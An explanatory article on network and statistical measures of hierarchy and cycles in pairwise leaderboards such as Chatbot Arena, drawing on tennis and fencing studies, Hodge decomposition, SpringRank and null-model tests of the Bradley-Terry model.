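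That inference is shaky because a pool of seven has three bouts per fencer, whereas a knockout has fewer than one. Luo and Magee found that the flow hierarchy of random networks falls steeply as the number of arrows per node rises, and hardly depends on the number of nodes. A sparse random network therefore has a high flow hierarchy, and because the measure cannot exceed 1, the real network's value cannot be much higher. If the random value is 0.8, the ratio of real to random can be at most 1.25. The ratio can go higher for the denser pool networks, even if their results are no more decisive.

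Counts of circular triads avoid that ceiling. Asztalos and colleagues calculated the share of complete triads that were circular. In tennis and in the sabre knockouts, this share did not differ significantly from that in randomised networks, but networks that included pool bouts had fewer circular triads than the randomised ones. They conclude that elimination tournaments produce less hierarchy and more cycles. The raw values of flow hierarchy and random walk hierarchy suggest the opposite, so the conclusion depends on the comparison with random networks.

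Arena does not eliminate a model for losing, so its votes are more like pool bouts than elimination bouts. But its pairings are also uneven, so two leaderboards can differ on these measures just because their schedules differ.

### Fewer cycles than the scores predict

*Cycle enrichment* is the most useful idea in the study for a leaderboard, because it compares the number of cycles with what one score per player would produce. It starts from an extended version of the Elo formula:

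P(i beats j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here α is the share of matches that are effectively coin tosses whatever the scores, and β sets how much a one-point lead is worth. With α = 0 and β = ln(10)/400, this is the ordinary Elo formula. Asztalos and colleagues fitted α and β to past results. They then kept the list of who played whom, drew a new winner for every match from these probabilities, and compared the number of circular triads:

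cycle enrichment = (circular triads in the real results) / (circular triads in the simulated results)

A value of 1 means that the scores predict the right number of cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A value above 1 would suggest that cycles occur more often than the scores predict.

The ratio was below 1 for both men's tennis and men's sabre as a whole, and slightly lower in sabre. Elo scores and the official ranking points gave roughly the same results. The ratio was significantly higher in the sabre knockouts than in the pools, which Asztalos and colleagues attribute to more upsets.

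Another possible reason is that players' form changes over time. A knockout has no complete triads, so every cycle in the knockout network combines results from at least two tournaments, which may be months apart. Changes in form between tournaments can create cycles even if one score per player is right on any given day. In a pool, all three bouts of a circular triad can take place in one session. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change in form, although the mix of voters and prompts can still change.

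In their discussion, Asztalos and colleagues treat the many cycles in tennis as a paradox, and as evidence of dynamics that standard rankings fail to capture. Their own ratio does not support this. Take three players who are 100 Elo points apart, so that the win rates are 64%, 64% and 76%. If each pair plays once, the results can form a circle in two directions, with a total probability of

0.64 × 0.64 × 0.24 + 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.76 = 0.20

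Coin tosses would give 0.25. A single score per player therefore predicts many cycles, and tennis had fewer than predicted, which is not evidence against a single score. The cycles refute the popular idea that top players are almost unbeatable, but Elo scores don't imply that they are.

It is not strong evidence for one either. The simulation used scores from the end of the previous year, which are an imprecise guide to how good players are now. Forecasts from imprecise scores are closer to 50%, so they produce more upsets and more cycles than real matches. If the forecasts for the three players above were based on gaps of 50 points instead of 100, the simulation would produce a cycle 23.5% of the time against a true rate of 19.7%. The ratio would then be 0.84 even though one score per player is exactly right. The ratio also averages over the whole network, so it could hide a surplus of cycles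 among a few players.

Leaderboards avoid the first problem, because the scores and the cycles can come from the same votes.

### Predicting the next match

Asztalos and colleagues also tested how well different measures predict matches by putting each one in place of the score in the formula above and using one year's values to forecast the next year's matches. They tested Elo scores, official ranking points, two-step reach, random walk centrality and reversed PageRank, which applies Google's original method of ranking web pages to arrows from losers to winners. The table gives the percentage of matches in which the predicted favourite lost.

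| Competition | Elo | Official points | Reversed PageRank | Two-step reach | Random walk centrality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men's tennis | 34.4 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 45.0 |
| Women's tennis | 33.9 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 43.7 |
| Men's sabre | 29.7 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 37.4 |
| Women's sabre | 32.0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Men's épée | 34.3 | 31.4 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 41.2 |
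| Women's épée | 30.4 | 27.8 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 37.1 |

(In foil, the women's errors for two-step reach and random walk centrality are identical to those in women's épée, which looks like a copying slip.)

In men's tennis, Elo and two-step reach are practically tied. In the fencing events above, the official points correctly predict the most winners, although in sabre Elo matches them on the average squared error of the forecast probabilities.

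Two-step reach is itself one number per player, and in this test it goes into the same formula as Elo, so its tie with Elo in tennis shows only that there is more than one way to build a decent score. To show that the network contains information that a single score misses, one would have to check whether network position improves a forecast that already uses Elo. Asztalos and colleagues compared the measures separately, so they did not test this.

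Random walk centrality does badly everywhere. In men's tennis its average squared error is 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving both players a 50% chance in every match. Its top five for 2015 began with Marcelo Arevalo and Marton Fucsovics and left out Novak Djokovic, who led the other four lists. The measure probably does badly because it divides by the number of players someone has beaten, which favours a player with a few good wins over one who beats almost everybody. Reversed PageRank also moves walkers from losers to winners but omits this division, and it gets 34.5% of matches wrong, compared with 45.0% for random walk centrality. Czégel and Palla found that the two measures correlate only moderately on average, and they point to the same difference.

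### Why the vote network gives zero

Arena's data are denser than tennis data. In the log that Bakshi and colleagues studied, 2,650 pairs of models had at least 50 decisive votes each, for a total of 1.14 million votes, or about 430 per pair. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B had 7,797 decisive votes, and the smaller model won about 2,750 of them.

With so many votes, almost every pair has arrows in both directions. Even a model that wins 90% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of winning 50 votes in a row. Ties make one-way arrows even rarer, because a tie counts as both a win and a loss for each model.

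If all the models have met and every pair has arrows both ways, every arrow is in a cycle, because an arrow and its reverse form one, and flow hierarchy is 0. Every model can reach every other in one step, so all have the same reach and global reaching centrality is 0. All the models have beaten the same number of opponents and lost to the same number, so they hold equal shares of walkers and random walk hierarchy is 0. These values would be the same whether the models were equally good, one score each described them perfectly, or they beat each other in circles. Cycle enrichment can't distinguish these cases either, because the real and simulated networks have identical arrows.

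A flow hierarchy of 0 in the vote network is a good sign. If it were above 0, at least one arrow would be in no cycle, and the models could be split into two groups, one of which had beaten the other but never lost to it. Moving the two groups' scores further apart would then always make the observed votes more probable, so the Bradley-Terry fit would have no finite solution.

Using the weights on the arrows does not rescue the measures:

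- Luo and Magee's weighted flow hierarchy divides the weight of the arrows in no cycle by the total weight, which is still 0.
- In the weighted reaching centrality of Mones and colleagues, a competitor's reach is the average weight along its shortest paths. If everyone has met and the weights are win rates, this is just each model's average win rate.
- Weighted random walk hierarchy is 0.22 for three models 100 Elo points apart. But it is 0 both for three models that split all their votes evenly and for three that beat each other 60–40 in a circle, so it cannot tell a cycle from a dead heat.

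### One upset in the majority network

The majority network solves this problem because it keeps one arrow per pair. The measures then vary with the results, but a single result can change them drastically.

If ten models are in perfect order and only the result between the first and the last is reversed, Landau's h falls from 1 to 0.81, but flow hierarchy falls from 1 to 0. The reversal creates cycles. For example, the second model beats the ninth, the ninth beats the tenth, the tenth now beats the first, and the first beats the second. Every other result is also in a cycle that includes the reversed one, so all 45 results are in cycles, although 44 of them agree with the original order.

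For global reaching centrality, count how many of the other nine models each one reaches in at most two steps:

| Model | Perfect order | Last beats first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 9 | 9 |
| 2nd | 8 | 9 |
| 3rd | 7 | 8 |
| 4th | 6 | 7 |
| 5th | 5 | 6 |
| 6th | 4 | 5 |
| 7th | 3 | 4 |
| 8th | 2 | 3 |
| 9th | 1 | 2 |
| 10th | 0 | 9 |

The first model no longer beats the tenth, but still reaches it through any of the eight models in between. Each of those eight beats the tenth, which beats the first, so each now reaches the first as well. The tenth reaches the first directly and the other eight through the first, so the lowest-ranked model has full reach.

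In perfect order, the shortfalls from nine are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, which add up to 45. After the upset they are 0 for the first, second and tenth models and 1 to 7 for the rest, which add up to 28. Dividing each shortfall by nine turns it into a share, and the formula for GRC divides by nine again:

GRC before = 45/81 = 0.56

GRC after = 28/81 = 0.35

With the unlimited reach of the original definition, every model would reach every other and GRC would drop to 0.

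Random walk hierarchy halves, from 0.56 to 0.28, and its ranking of the models no longer makes sense. The first model has lost only to the tenth, and the tenth has beaten only the first, so a walker at the first model moves to the tenth with probability 1/(1 × 1) = 1. The first model's share of walkers falls from 24.7% to 3.8%, the lowest of any model. The tenth model's share rises from 3.3% to 13.7%, the highest, just above the second model's.

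An upset lowers flow hierarchy more when the two models are further apart in the ranking. If the third model beats the first, only three of the 45 arrows are in a cycle and flow hierarchy is 0.93. If the sixth beats the first, 15 are in a cycle and it is 0.67. Upsets between distant ranks would be rare on a leaderboard with large score gaps, but the top ten models on a chat leaderboard have similar scores. In the Arena table from the first section, the tenth model would still be ahead of the leader after 100 votes about 13% of the time. That single upset would reduce the flow hierarchy of an otherwise perfect top ten to 0.

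A flow hierarchy of 0 also cannot distinguish one upset from complete disorder, whereas Landau's h can. If coin tosses decided every pair among ten models, the majority network would be a single strongly connected component about 96% of the time, again giving a flow hierarchy of 0.

The components are more useful than the share of arrows. If every pair has a winner, each model in a higher component beats every model in a lower one, so the components divide the board into tiers. In the earlier example, three groups of three models each form a circle and a tenth model is at the bottom. Flow hierarchy is 0.80, which doesn't show where the order fails. The components are the three groups and the last model, which shows that the order is clear between tiers and missing within them. If the top ten of 129 models form one component and the rest are in perfect order, flow hierarchy is 0.995, but the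 components show that the top ten models share a tier with no clear order.

Tiers are as sensitive to a single upset as the measure built on them. If the 129th model beats the first, all 129 merge into one tier. Before concluding that a large tier has no order, it is worth removing one or two results based on few votes to see whether the tier splits.

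## Measuring how far the margins depart from one score

A 51% win and a 90% win produce the same arrow in the majority network. Their log-odds are 0.04 and 2.20, equivalent to gaps of 7 and 382 Elo points. A slight change in the mix of voters could reverse the 51% result, and someone who picked the less preferred model would lose very little. Neither is true of the 90% result, so a measure of how badly a set of scores fits should take the margins into account.

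Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, illustrate the difference with three competitors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Landau's h is 0 whether all three win rates are 99% or 51%. Their measure is 7.96 at 99% and 0.07 at 51%. They also consider a case without a cycle, in which A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time but A beats C only 51% of the time. The majority results put the three in a perfect order, yet the product rule would put A's odds against C at 9,801 to 1. Their measure for this case is about 5.3, closer to its value for the 99% cycle than for the 51% cycle.

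This measure comes from the *Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition*, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied to ranking. The decomposition splits the results into a part that one score per model can explain and a remainder that no set of scores can explain.

### Scores and a remainder

The method starts with the log-odds for each pair:

Y(A,B) = ln odds(A over B)

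It then looks for the scores whose differences come closest to these values, by making the following sum over all pairs as small as possible:

Σ w(A,B) × [Y(A,B) − (s(A) − s(B))]²

The weight w(A,B) can be the number of votes for the pair, or 1 to treat all pairs alike. Pairs that never met have a weight of 0, so their results don't have to be filled in at random. This is ordinary least squares, which is fast even for a large leaderboard. Arena's Bradley-Terry fit maximises the probability of the votes, but the two methods give similar scores in the examples below.

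If all n models have met and every pair has the same weight, a model's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by n:

s(A) = [Y(A,B) + Y(A,C) + …] / n

The *remainder* for a pair is the part of its log-odds that the scores miss, and the *cyclic share* compares the squared remainders with the squared log-odds:

R(A,B) = Y(A,B) − (s(A) − s(B))

cyclic share = Σ w R² / Σ w Y²

The squared score differences and squared remainders add up to the squared log-odds, so the share is always between 0 and 1. Strang and colleagues' relative measure is the square root of this share, so a share of 0.09 is 0.30 on their scale.

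The remainder is cyclic because, at the best fit, each model's weighted remainders sum to zero. If A's summed to more than zero, A would be doing better overall than its score implies, and raising the score would improve the fit. So when A does better than expected against B, B does worse than expected against A and must do better than expected against another model. Following these surpluses from model to model eventually leads back to one already visited.

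Strang and colleagues call a set of results "arbitrage free" if it follows the product rule, by analogy with exchange rates. If the rates are consistent, changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars yields no profit. Jiang and colleagues checked the rates among seven currencies and found that one value per currency explained them all, within rounding error.

### A cyclic remainder without a cycle

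With three models and equal weights, the whole remainder depends on one number:

c = Y(A,B) + Y(B,C) + Y(C,A)

The product rule holds exactly when c is 0. Otherwise the fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, so A over B, B over C and C over A each have a remainder of c/3.

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A 60% win rate has log-odds of ln 1.5 = 0.405, or 70 Elo points. Each model has log-odds of +0.405 against one rival and −0.405 against the other, so all three scores are 0. The scores therefore account for none of the margins, and the cyclic share is 100%.

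Now reverse one result, so that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, again each 60% of the time. The scores are 2y/3 for A, 0 for B and −2y/3 for C:

| Pair | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | y | 2y/3 | y/3 |
| B over C | y | 2y/3 | y/3 |
| A over C | y | 4y/3 | −y/3 |

The cyclic share is 3(y/3)² / 3y² = 1/9. The majority network has no cycle, and h is 1. But the scores put A 94 points above C, which implies a 63% win rate, and they imply 57% for each of the other two pairs. The remainder of −y/3 for A over C is the same as +y/3 for C over A, so the remainders form a cycle even though the results do not. A cyclic remainder therefore measures how far the product rule fails and does not prove that the results contain a cycle.

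In larger boards, the remainder for a pair is an average of such discrepancies. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, give the formula for equal weights:

R(A,B) = (1/n) × Σ [Y(A,B) + Y(B,K) + Y(K,A)]

The sum runs over every model K, and the terms for K = A and K = B are 0. A large remainder thus means that the direct result between A and B differs, in the same direction, from the margins implied by their results against many other models.

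There is also a direct link to Landau's index. If every pair has a winner and all the margins are equal, a model's score depends only on how many rivals it beats, and the cyclic share becomes

1 − 2(n+1)h / 3n

For a perfect order, this share is 1/9 with three models, 0.27 with ten and almost 1/3 with a very large number. A board can therefore have h = 1 even though its scores fail to account for up to a third of the squared log-odds, because the top model beats the bottom one by no more than it beats the runner-up.

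### Reading the cyclic share

The share does not measure how large the remainders are. If three models form a circle in which each beats the next, the share is 100% whether they win 99% or 51% of the time. The remainders, however, are 798 Elo points per pair at 99% and only 7 at 51%. Reports should therefore give the typical remainder in Elo points along with the share.

Weak models can also lower the cyclic share even when the top models still form a cycle. If we add a fourth model to the 60% circle and each of the other three beats it 90% of the time, the remainders within the circle are still 70 points each, but the cyclic share falls from 100% to 3% because the lopsided new results dominate the total. Landau's h has the same weakness on large boards. For both measures, the remedy is to compute the value for the top group alone as well.

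Jiang and colleagues propose a check on individual pairs, the *relative curl*:

c / (3 × score difference)

If the relative curl is above 1 in absolute value, the discrepancy in a triad is larger than the score difference between two of its members. In a test on six films rated by Netflix customers, two films were compared only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. *Witness* and *October Sky* had nearly equal scores, and their relative curl was 3.6 in one triad and 4.1 in another. Their order also changed with the method of comparison, so neither order deserved much trust.

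The cyclic share for these films was 0.30 when Jiang and colleagues counted how often customers preferred one film to another, and 0.77 when they averaged the differences in stars. They also report 1.15 for ratios of stars, which must be an error because the share cannot exceed 1. The other two figures show that the share depends on how we express a result. We can test the product rule only with log-odds, since plain differences in win rate leave a small remainder even on a perfect Bradley-Terry board.

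Jiang and colleagues further divide the remainder into a local part, from cycles among three competitors who have all met, and a global or *harmonic* part, from longer cycles in which some pairs never met. If every pair has met, the harmonic part is always zero, even when the last model beats the first. So the order between distant competitors can be unreliable even when the local part dominates, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that it is then unreliable only among close ones. Strang and colleagues do not treat groups of three as special, because four competitors who each beat the next in a circle 99% of the time are clearly cyclic whether or not the other two pairs have met.

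Strang and colleagues also explain what a large share would mean about the competitors. They assume that competitors' traits are independent draws from one population and that these traits determine the win rates. Let ρ be the correlation between A's log-odds against one random rival and its log-odds against another. If all pairs can meet, the expected squared remainder, as a fraction of the expected squared log-odds, is

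(1 − 2ρ) × (1 − 2/n)

If only the scores matter, ρ is ½ and there is no remainder. If a model's result against one rival does not help predict its result against another, ρ is 0 and the remainder is almost the whole. On a large board, a remainder of 10% would correspond to a ρ of about 0.45.

Log-odds can be infinite when votes are few. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Strang and colleagues use a basketball example in which the Cleveland Cavaliers won both their games against the San Antonio Spurs. The log-odds of a 2–0 record are infinite, so the least-squares fit needs an adjustment, such as adding half a win to each side. Okahara and colleagues avoid this by adding a cyclic term to the Bradley-Terry model and fitting it directly to the wins and losses. Random error in the votes also produces a remainder, so the remainder needs a significance test before it is treated as evidence against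 the scores.

### Slater's count, SpringRank and trophic incoherence

*Slater's measure* is the smallest number of arrows in the majority network that we would have to reverse to remove every cycle:

Slater = minimum over all orders of (pairs in which the lower-placed model has the majority)

Slater's measure counts every upset equally. If the last of ten models beats the first on an otherwise ordered board, the measure is 1, although that one result creates eight circular triads and reduces flow hierarchy to 0. The measure is 0 for any board whose majorities follow an order, whatever the margins, including a perfect Bradley-Terry board. A related method, the *Kemeny rule*, can weight each reversed arrow by its margin, so that reversing a 51% win adds less to the total than reversing a 90% win.

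Both are hard to compute. Ten models have 3.6 million possible orders, and no known method is fast for every large board. Searching for the best order can also make weak evidence look convincing. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, found an order for a group of Asian elephants that only a few results contradicted, but their significance test showed no evidence of a hierarchy.

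De Bacco and colleagues' own method, *SpringRank*, treats every win as a spring that pulls the winner to a position exactly one unit above the loser. If A(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, the total energy of the springs is

H = ½ × Σ A(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j) − 1)²

The best positions are those with the lowest energy. Upsets raise the energy, but so do wins over much weaker opponents, because they stretch the spring beyond one unit. Even a leaderboard that fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly never reaches zero energy. For example, if the stronger of two models wins a share p of the votes, the best distance between them is 2p − 1, and some energy remains unless p is 1.

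This design suits networks in which contact suggests similar rank, such as universities hiring each other's graduates. SpringRank assigned higher probabilities to the correct results than Bradley-Terry did in most trials on each of De Bacco and colleagues' nine real datasets, including college basketball. But Arena chooses which models to pair, so a pairing is not evidence that two models are close in quality. SpringRank's good predictions also do not make its energy a test of the product rule.

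*Trophic incoherence* comes from the study of food webs, where a species' trophic level is its height in the food chain. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, find the levels that minimise

F₀ = Σ w × (level difference along the arrow − 1)² / Σ w

F₀ is 0 if every arrow spans exactly one level and 1 if all the levels are equal. If the weights are the numbers of wins, F₀ is twice SpringRank's energy per contest.

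The table compares the measures on three small boards, with the same number of votes for each pair. On the Bradley-Terry board, adjacent models are 100 points apart, so the win rates are 64%, 64% and 76%.

| Measure | Best value | Bradley-Terry board | Ordered, all wins 60% | Circle, all wins 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landau's h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slater's measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
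| F₀, majority network | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| F₀, vote network | 0 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Cyclic share | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

Only the cyclic share gives the Bradley-Terry board a perfect value and the 60% ordered board a worse one. In the vote network, F₀ mostly reflects how close the contests are. It would approach 1 for any board of nearly equal models, even if the product rule held exactly. In a majority network where every pair has a winner, F₀ gives no information beyond Landau's h, because it equals 1 − 2(n+1)h/(3n), the formula given above for equal margins.

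MacKay and colleagues also let each arrow have its own target instead of 1, and suggest using goal differences as the targets for football results. If the targets are log-odds and the weights are vote counts, trophic incoherence becomes the cyclic share.

### How scores come to depend on the schedule

Hamilton and colleagues prove that when the product rule fails, Elo ratings also depend on how often each pair meets. Like the Bradley-Terry fit, Elo ratings tend to settle where each player's expected number of wins, given the schedule, equals the actual number. If the product rule holds, the true scores give the right number of wins for every pair, so it makes no difference which pairs meet most. If it fails, the errors can only cancel when added up across a player's opponents, and the pairs that meet most count most in that sum.

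Hamilton and colleagues' proof uses schedules in which only a few pairs meet. Such schedules can change the ranking in the circle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the schedule includes only A–B and B–C, the scores rank A first, B second and C third, with 70 points between neighbours. If it includes only B–C and C–A, the order is B, C, A, even though the win rates are the same.

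Less extreme schedules have the same effect. Suppose A and B meet 300 times and the other pairs 100 times each. A then wins 180 votes against B and 40 against C, a total of 220. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A 40 points above B and 20 above C, which predicts 167 wins against B and 53 against C, also 220. Giving the extra votes to a different pair puts a different model on top:

| Votes A–B | Votes B–C | Votes C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
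| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 0 | +20 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | −20 | 0 | +20 |

The cyclic share also depends on the schedule if we weight pairs by their votes. With 300 votes for one pair and 100 for each of the others, it falls from 100% to 77%, because the fit matches the margin of the pair with the most votes more closely. Equal weights avoid this, but they give a pair with 50 votes as much influence as one with 5,000.

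Even without a cycle, the order of the ratings can depend on how often each pair meets. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, warn that Elo can fail to produce a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even if the true results are transitive. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. The majority network ranks A first because A beats both rivals. With equal votes per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B 27 points above A, because B's large margin over C gives it more total wins. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, A leads B by 8 points. Landau's h is 1 and Slater's measure is 0 under both schedules, but the cyclic share with equal weights is 14%.

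### Uneven sampling on Arena

The schedule on Arena has been very uneven. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million battles among 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. The highest daily sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google was 34%, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. Daily peaks exaggerate the lasting imbalance, but OpenAI still received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Of the models that Arena had silently retired, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

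Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they say the study began when they found one of those models undersampled. They also report that Arena committed to a consistent sampling rate in December 2024 but that disparities continued. They are concerned that providers can train on the data they receive, and that some could test many private variants and publish only the best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. Choosing the luckiest of several variants inflates a score without creating a cycle.

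Uneven sampling distorts the scores only where the product rule fails, as it does for the two versions of Llama 3. In July 2025, Arena began giving rarer battles more weight, which should remove most of this distortion but does not make the sampling more even. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena return to the sampling method its founders had proposed, which sends votes to the pairs with the most uncertain results. That method would also produce unequal counts, so the fit would still need the weights.

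Even with equal weights, the scores depend on which models are on the leaderboard. For example, we can add a copy of C to the 60% circle, with equal votes for every pair and an even split between C and its copy. A now loses to two models and B beats two, so the fit puts B 35 points above A, although A still beats B 60% of the time. If a provider releases two nearly identical models, or Arena retires one of them, the order of two other models can change without any new votes between them.

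## Telling real cycles from chance

If several models are almost equally good, some arrows in the majority network will point the wrong way by chance, and one wrong arrow can create a cycle. A cycle is therefore evidence against a leaderboard's scores only if chance would rarely have produced it.

### How often luck makes a cycle

If three models are equally good, each pairwise majority is a coin toss, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't lower that rate, because the models have no true order to find.

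If the models do differ, the chance of a cycle depends on the gaps and the number of votes. Suppose A is 20 Elo points above B, B is 20 above C, and each pair has 200 votes. A's true win rate is 52.9% against B and 55.7% against C. A should win about 106 of its 200 votes against B, with a standard deviation of 7, so B finishes ahead about 21% of the time (if a coin toss settles a 100–100 split). C finishes ahead of B equally often, and ahead of A about 5% of the time. The results can form a circle in two directions, so the chance of a cycle is

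0.79 × 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.95 = 0.07

In the first term, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the second, all three results are reversed.

The same calculation for other gaps and vote counts gives these chances of a cycle:

| Gap between neighbours | 50 votes per pair | 200 votes per pair | 1,000 votes per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 23% | 18% | 5% |
| 20 points | 18% | 7% | 0.1% |
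| 50 points | 4% | 0.04% | below 0.01% |

Public vote data are often at the low end of this range. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a release of about 136,000 Arena votes on 53 models. An even spread over the 1,378 pairs of models would give each pair about 99 votes. With that many votes, three models 20 points apart would form a cycle about 13% of the time. The analysis kept only 23 of the models so that each pair would have enough votes.

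The number of chance cycles grows quickly with the size of the group. In the Arena table from the first section, the top ten models span 35 points. Suppose their scores are exactly right and evenly spaced, and each pair has 200 votes. On average, 20 of the 120 triads would then be circular and Landau's h would be 0.51. Even with 2,000 votes per pair, there would be three or four circular triads on average and h would average 0.92. An h of about 0.5 in this top ten is therefore not evidence against a single score when each pair has 200 votes, because a single score predicts that value.

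The Werewolf results in *Game Arena*, which contain no cycles, show the same effect in real data. The researchers randomly sampled the 31,472 games with replacement and counted the cycles in each sample. Samples as large as the original averaged 0.047 cycles, but samples of 1,000 games averaged 2.048.

Resampling of this kind shows how stable the observed results are. It doesn't show whether a cycle is real, because most resamples would reproduce the cycle even if it arose by chance. To distinguish real cycles from chance ones, we need to know what the results would look like if there were no real cycles.

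### Choosing a null model

A *null model* is a rule for generating comparison networks that lack the structure we are looking for. We compute the same measure on the real network and on many generated ones, and check whether the real value is unusual. The result depends on which features of the real data the null model preserves.

The Erdős–Rényi model places every arrow at random, so it changes which pairs met as well as who won. A difference from the real network may therefore reflect only the schedule. Randomising just the directions of the existing arrows avoids this problem. Shizuka and McDonald used this method for their main analysis of animal groups because animals may meet for reasons unrelated to dominance, such as kinship or a preference for the same place. They got the same general results with random pairings. If every pair has met and has a winner, the two null models are identical.

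Both compare the results with coin tosses, a low standard that almost every animal group passed. If coin tosses decided every comparison between ten models, the models would form 30 circular triads on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A top ten with 20 circular triads is therefore about two standard deviations more orderly than chance, but its order may still be useless to someone choosing between the top three.

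In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober object to a similar comparison. Several studies had called people's preferences intransitive only if intransitive patterns were more common than coin tosses would produce. By that rule, someone who answers every question at random counts as transitive. The problem gets worse with more options, because almost every random pattern then contains a cycle. With ten options, only about one in ten million random patterns has no cycle.

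The configuration model, which keeps each competitor's number of wins and losses, can be informative for tennis, where most pairs never meet. But in a complete majority network, the win totals alone determine h. For the ten-model board on which the last model beats the first, 1,000 randomised versions with the same totals would all have the same h. Shizuka and McDonald avoided this null model even for incomplete networks, because the number of rivals each animal dominates is part of the hierarchy they wanted to measure.

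A test of whether one score per model is enough should compare the real votes with votes simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, using the real number of votes for each pair. In the simulated votes, one score per model is exactly right, so cycles arise only by chance. Cycle enrichment in tennis and fencing follows the same idea.

The table compares the four null models for the top ten described above, with every pair decided:

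| Null model | What it keeps | Average circular triads | What it can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random arrows | Number of models and arrows | 30 | Whether there is any hierarchy |
| Random directions | Which pairs met | 30 | Whether results are more orderly than coin tosses |
| Fixed wins and losses | Each model's totals | Same as observed | Nothing, if the measure is h |
| Simulated votes | Scores and votes per pair | About 20 | Whether one score per model is enough |

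### Simulating votes from the scores

The simulation takes five steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to the real votes.
2. For each pair, draw as many votes as it really had, using the win rate that the scores imply.
3. Fit new scores to the simulated votes.
4. Compute the measure, such as the cyclic share, on the simulated board.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and count how often the simulated value is as extreme as the real one.

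If the fit counts a tie as half a win, the simulation should produce ties at the real rate. If 35% of votes are ties and the simulation replaces each with a coin toss, it overstates the random error in a win rate by about 24% for evenly matched models, which makes real departures from the product rule harder to detect. Dependence between votes causes the opposite problem. If one person votes many times, or many people try the same prompt, the real results vary more than independent simulated votes would, and the test produces false positives.

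The number of cycles is also a poor measure here. Random error makes the fitted scores more spread out than the true ones, by about 20% in the example with ten models and 200 votes per pair. Models simulated from the fitted scores are therefore too easy to tell apart and form too few cycles, so the real leaderboard looks more cyclic than it should.

A measure of how far the votes are from the fitted win rates mostly avoids this problem. The standard one is

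X² = Σ (actual wins − expected wins)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of votes for a pair and p is the win rate that the scores imply. If one score per model is right and every pair has plenty of votes, X² averages about (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 for m models. This is the number of pairs minus the number of scores that the fit can adjust. For ten models, it is 45 − 9 = 36, and X² exceeds 51 only 5% of the time.

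X² can also detect errors that leave no cycle. In the earlier example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 55%, each rate is five points from the one the fitted scores imply. With 100 votes per pair, X² is 3.1, which is below the 5% limit of 3.84 for three models, so the differences could be due to chance. With 200 votes per pair and the same win rates, X² rises to 6.1 and the single-score model fails the test.

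*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a more formal test of whether a set of comparisons fits the model (Luce extended the Bradley-Terry model to choices among more than two options). Like X², it tests a much stricter condition than whether the language models have an order.

Models can fail such a test even when one score each is enough, because the Bradley-Terry curve may have the wrong shape. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60%, and A beats C 65%. The product rule requires 69% for A against C, but a flatter curve could fit all three results with one score per model. No increasing curve could fit 60%, 60% and 55%, because a larger gap in scores would then have to produce a lower win rate.

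Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a null model to make this distinction. They asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items, such as two jokes or two cities. Their null model gives each item one score and uses the data to estimate the curve relating score gap to win rate, requiring only that the curve rise. They measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which any such curve guarantees. For nearly every combination of language model and task, the shortfall was larger than the null model predicted. The data were the language models' own choices, not votes on their answers, but the same null model would work for a leaderboard that fails the Bradley-Terry test.

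### Rejecting an order and affirming one

A weaker condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that the models have an order, whatever the margins. We can test it by assuming that it holds and looking for strong evidence of a cycle, or by assuming that it fails and looking for strong evidence of an order.

Most tests start by assuming an order. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people repeated choices between five gambles and reported intransitive preferences. He chose eight of 18 volunteers because a pilot study suggested that they were prone to inconsistent choices, and each compared every pair of gambles 20 times. The usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply to tests of such results, because the set of win rates that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity has corners and edges. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the results with a suitable distribution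 in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant.

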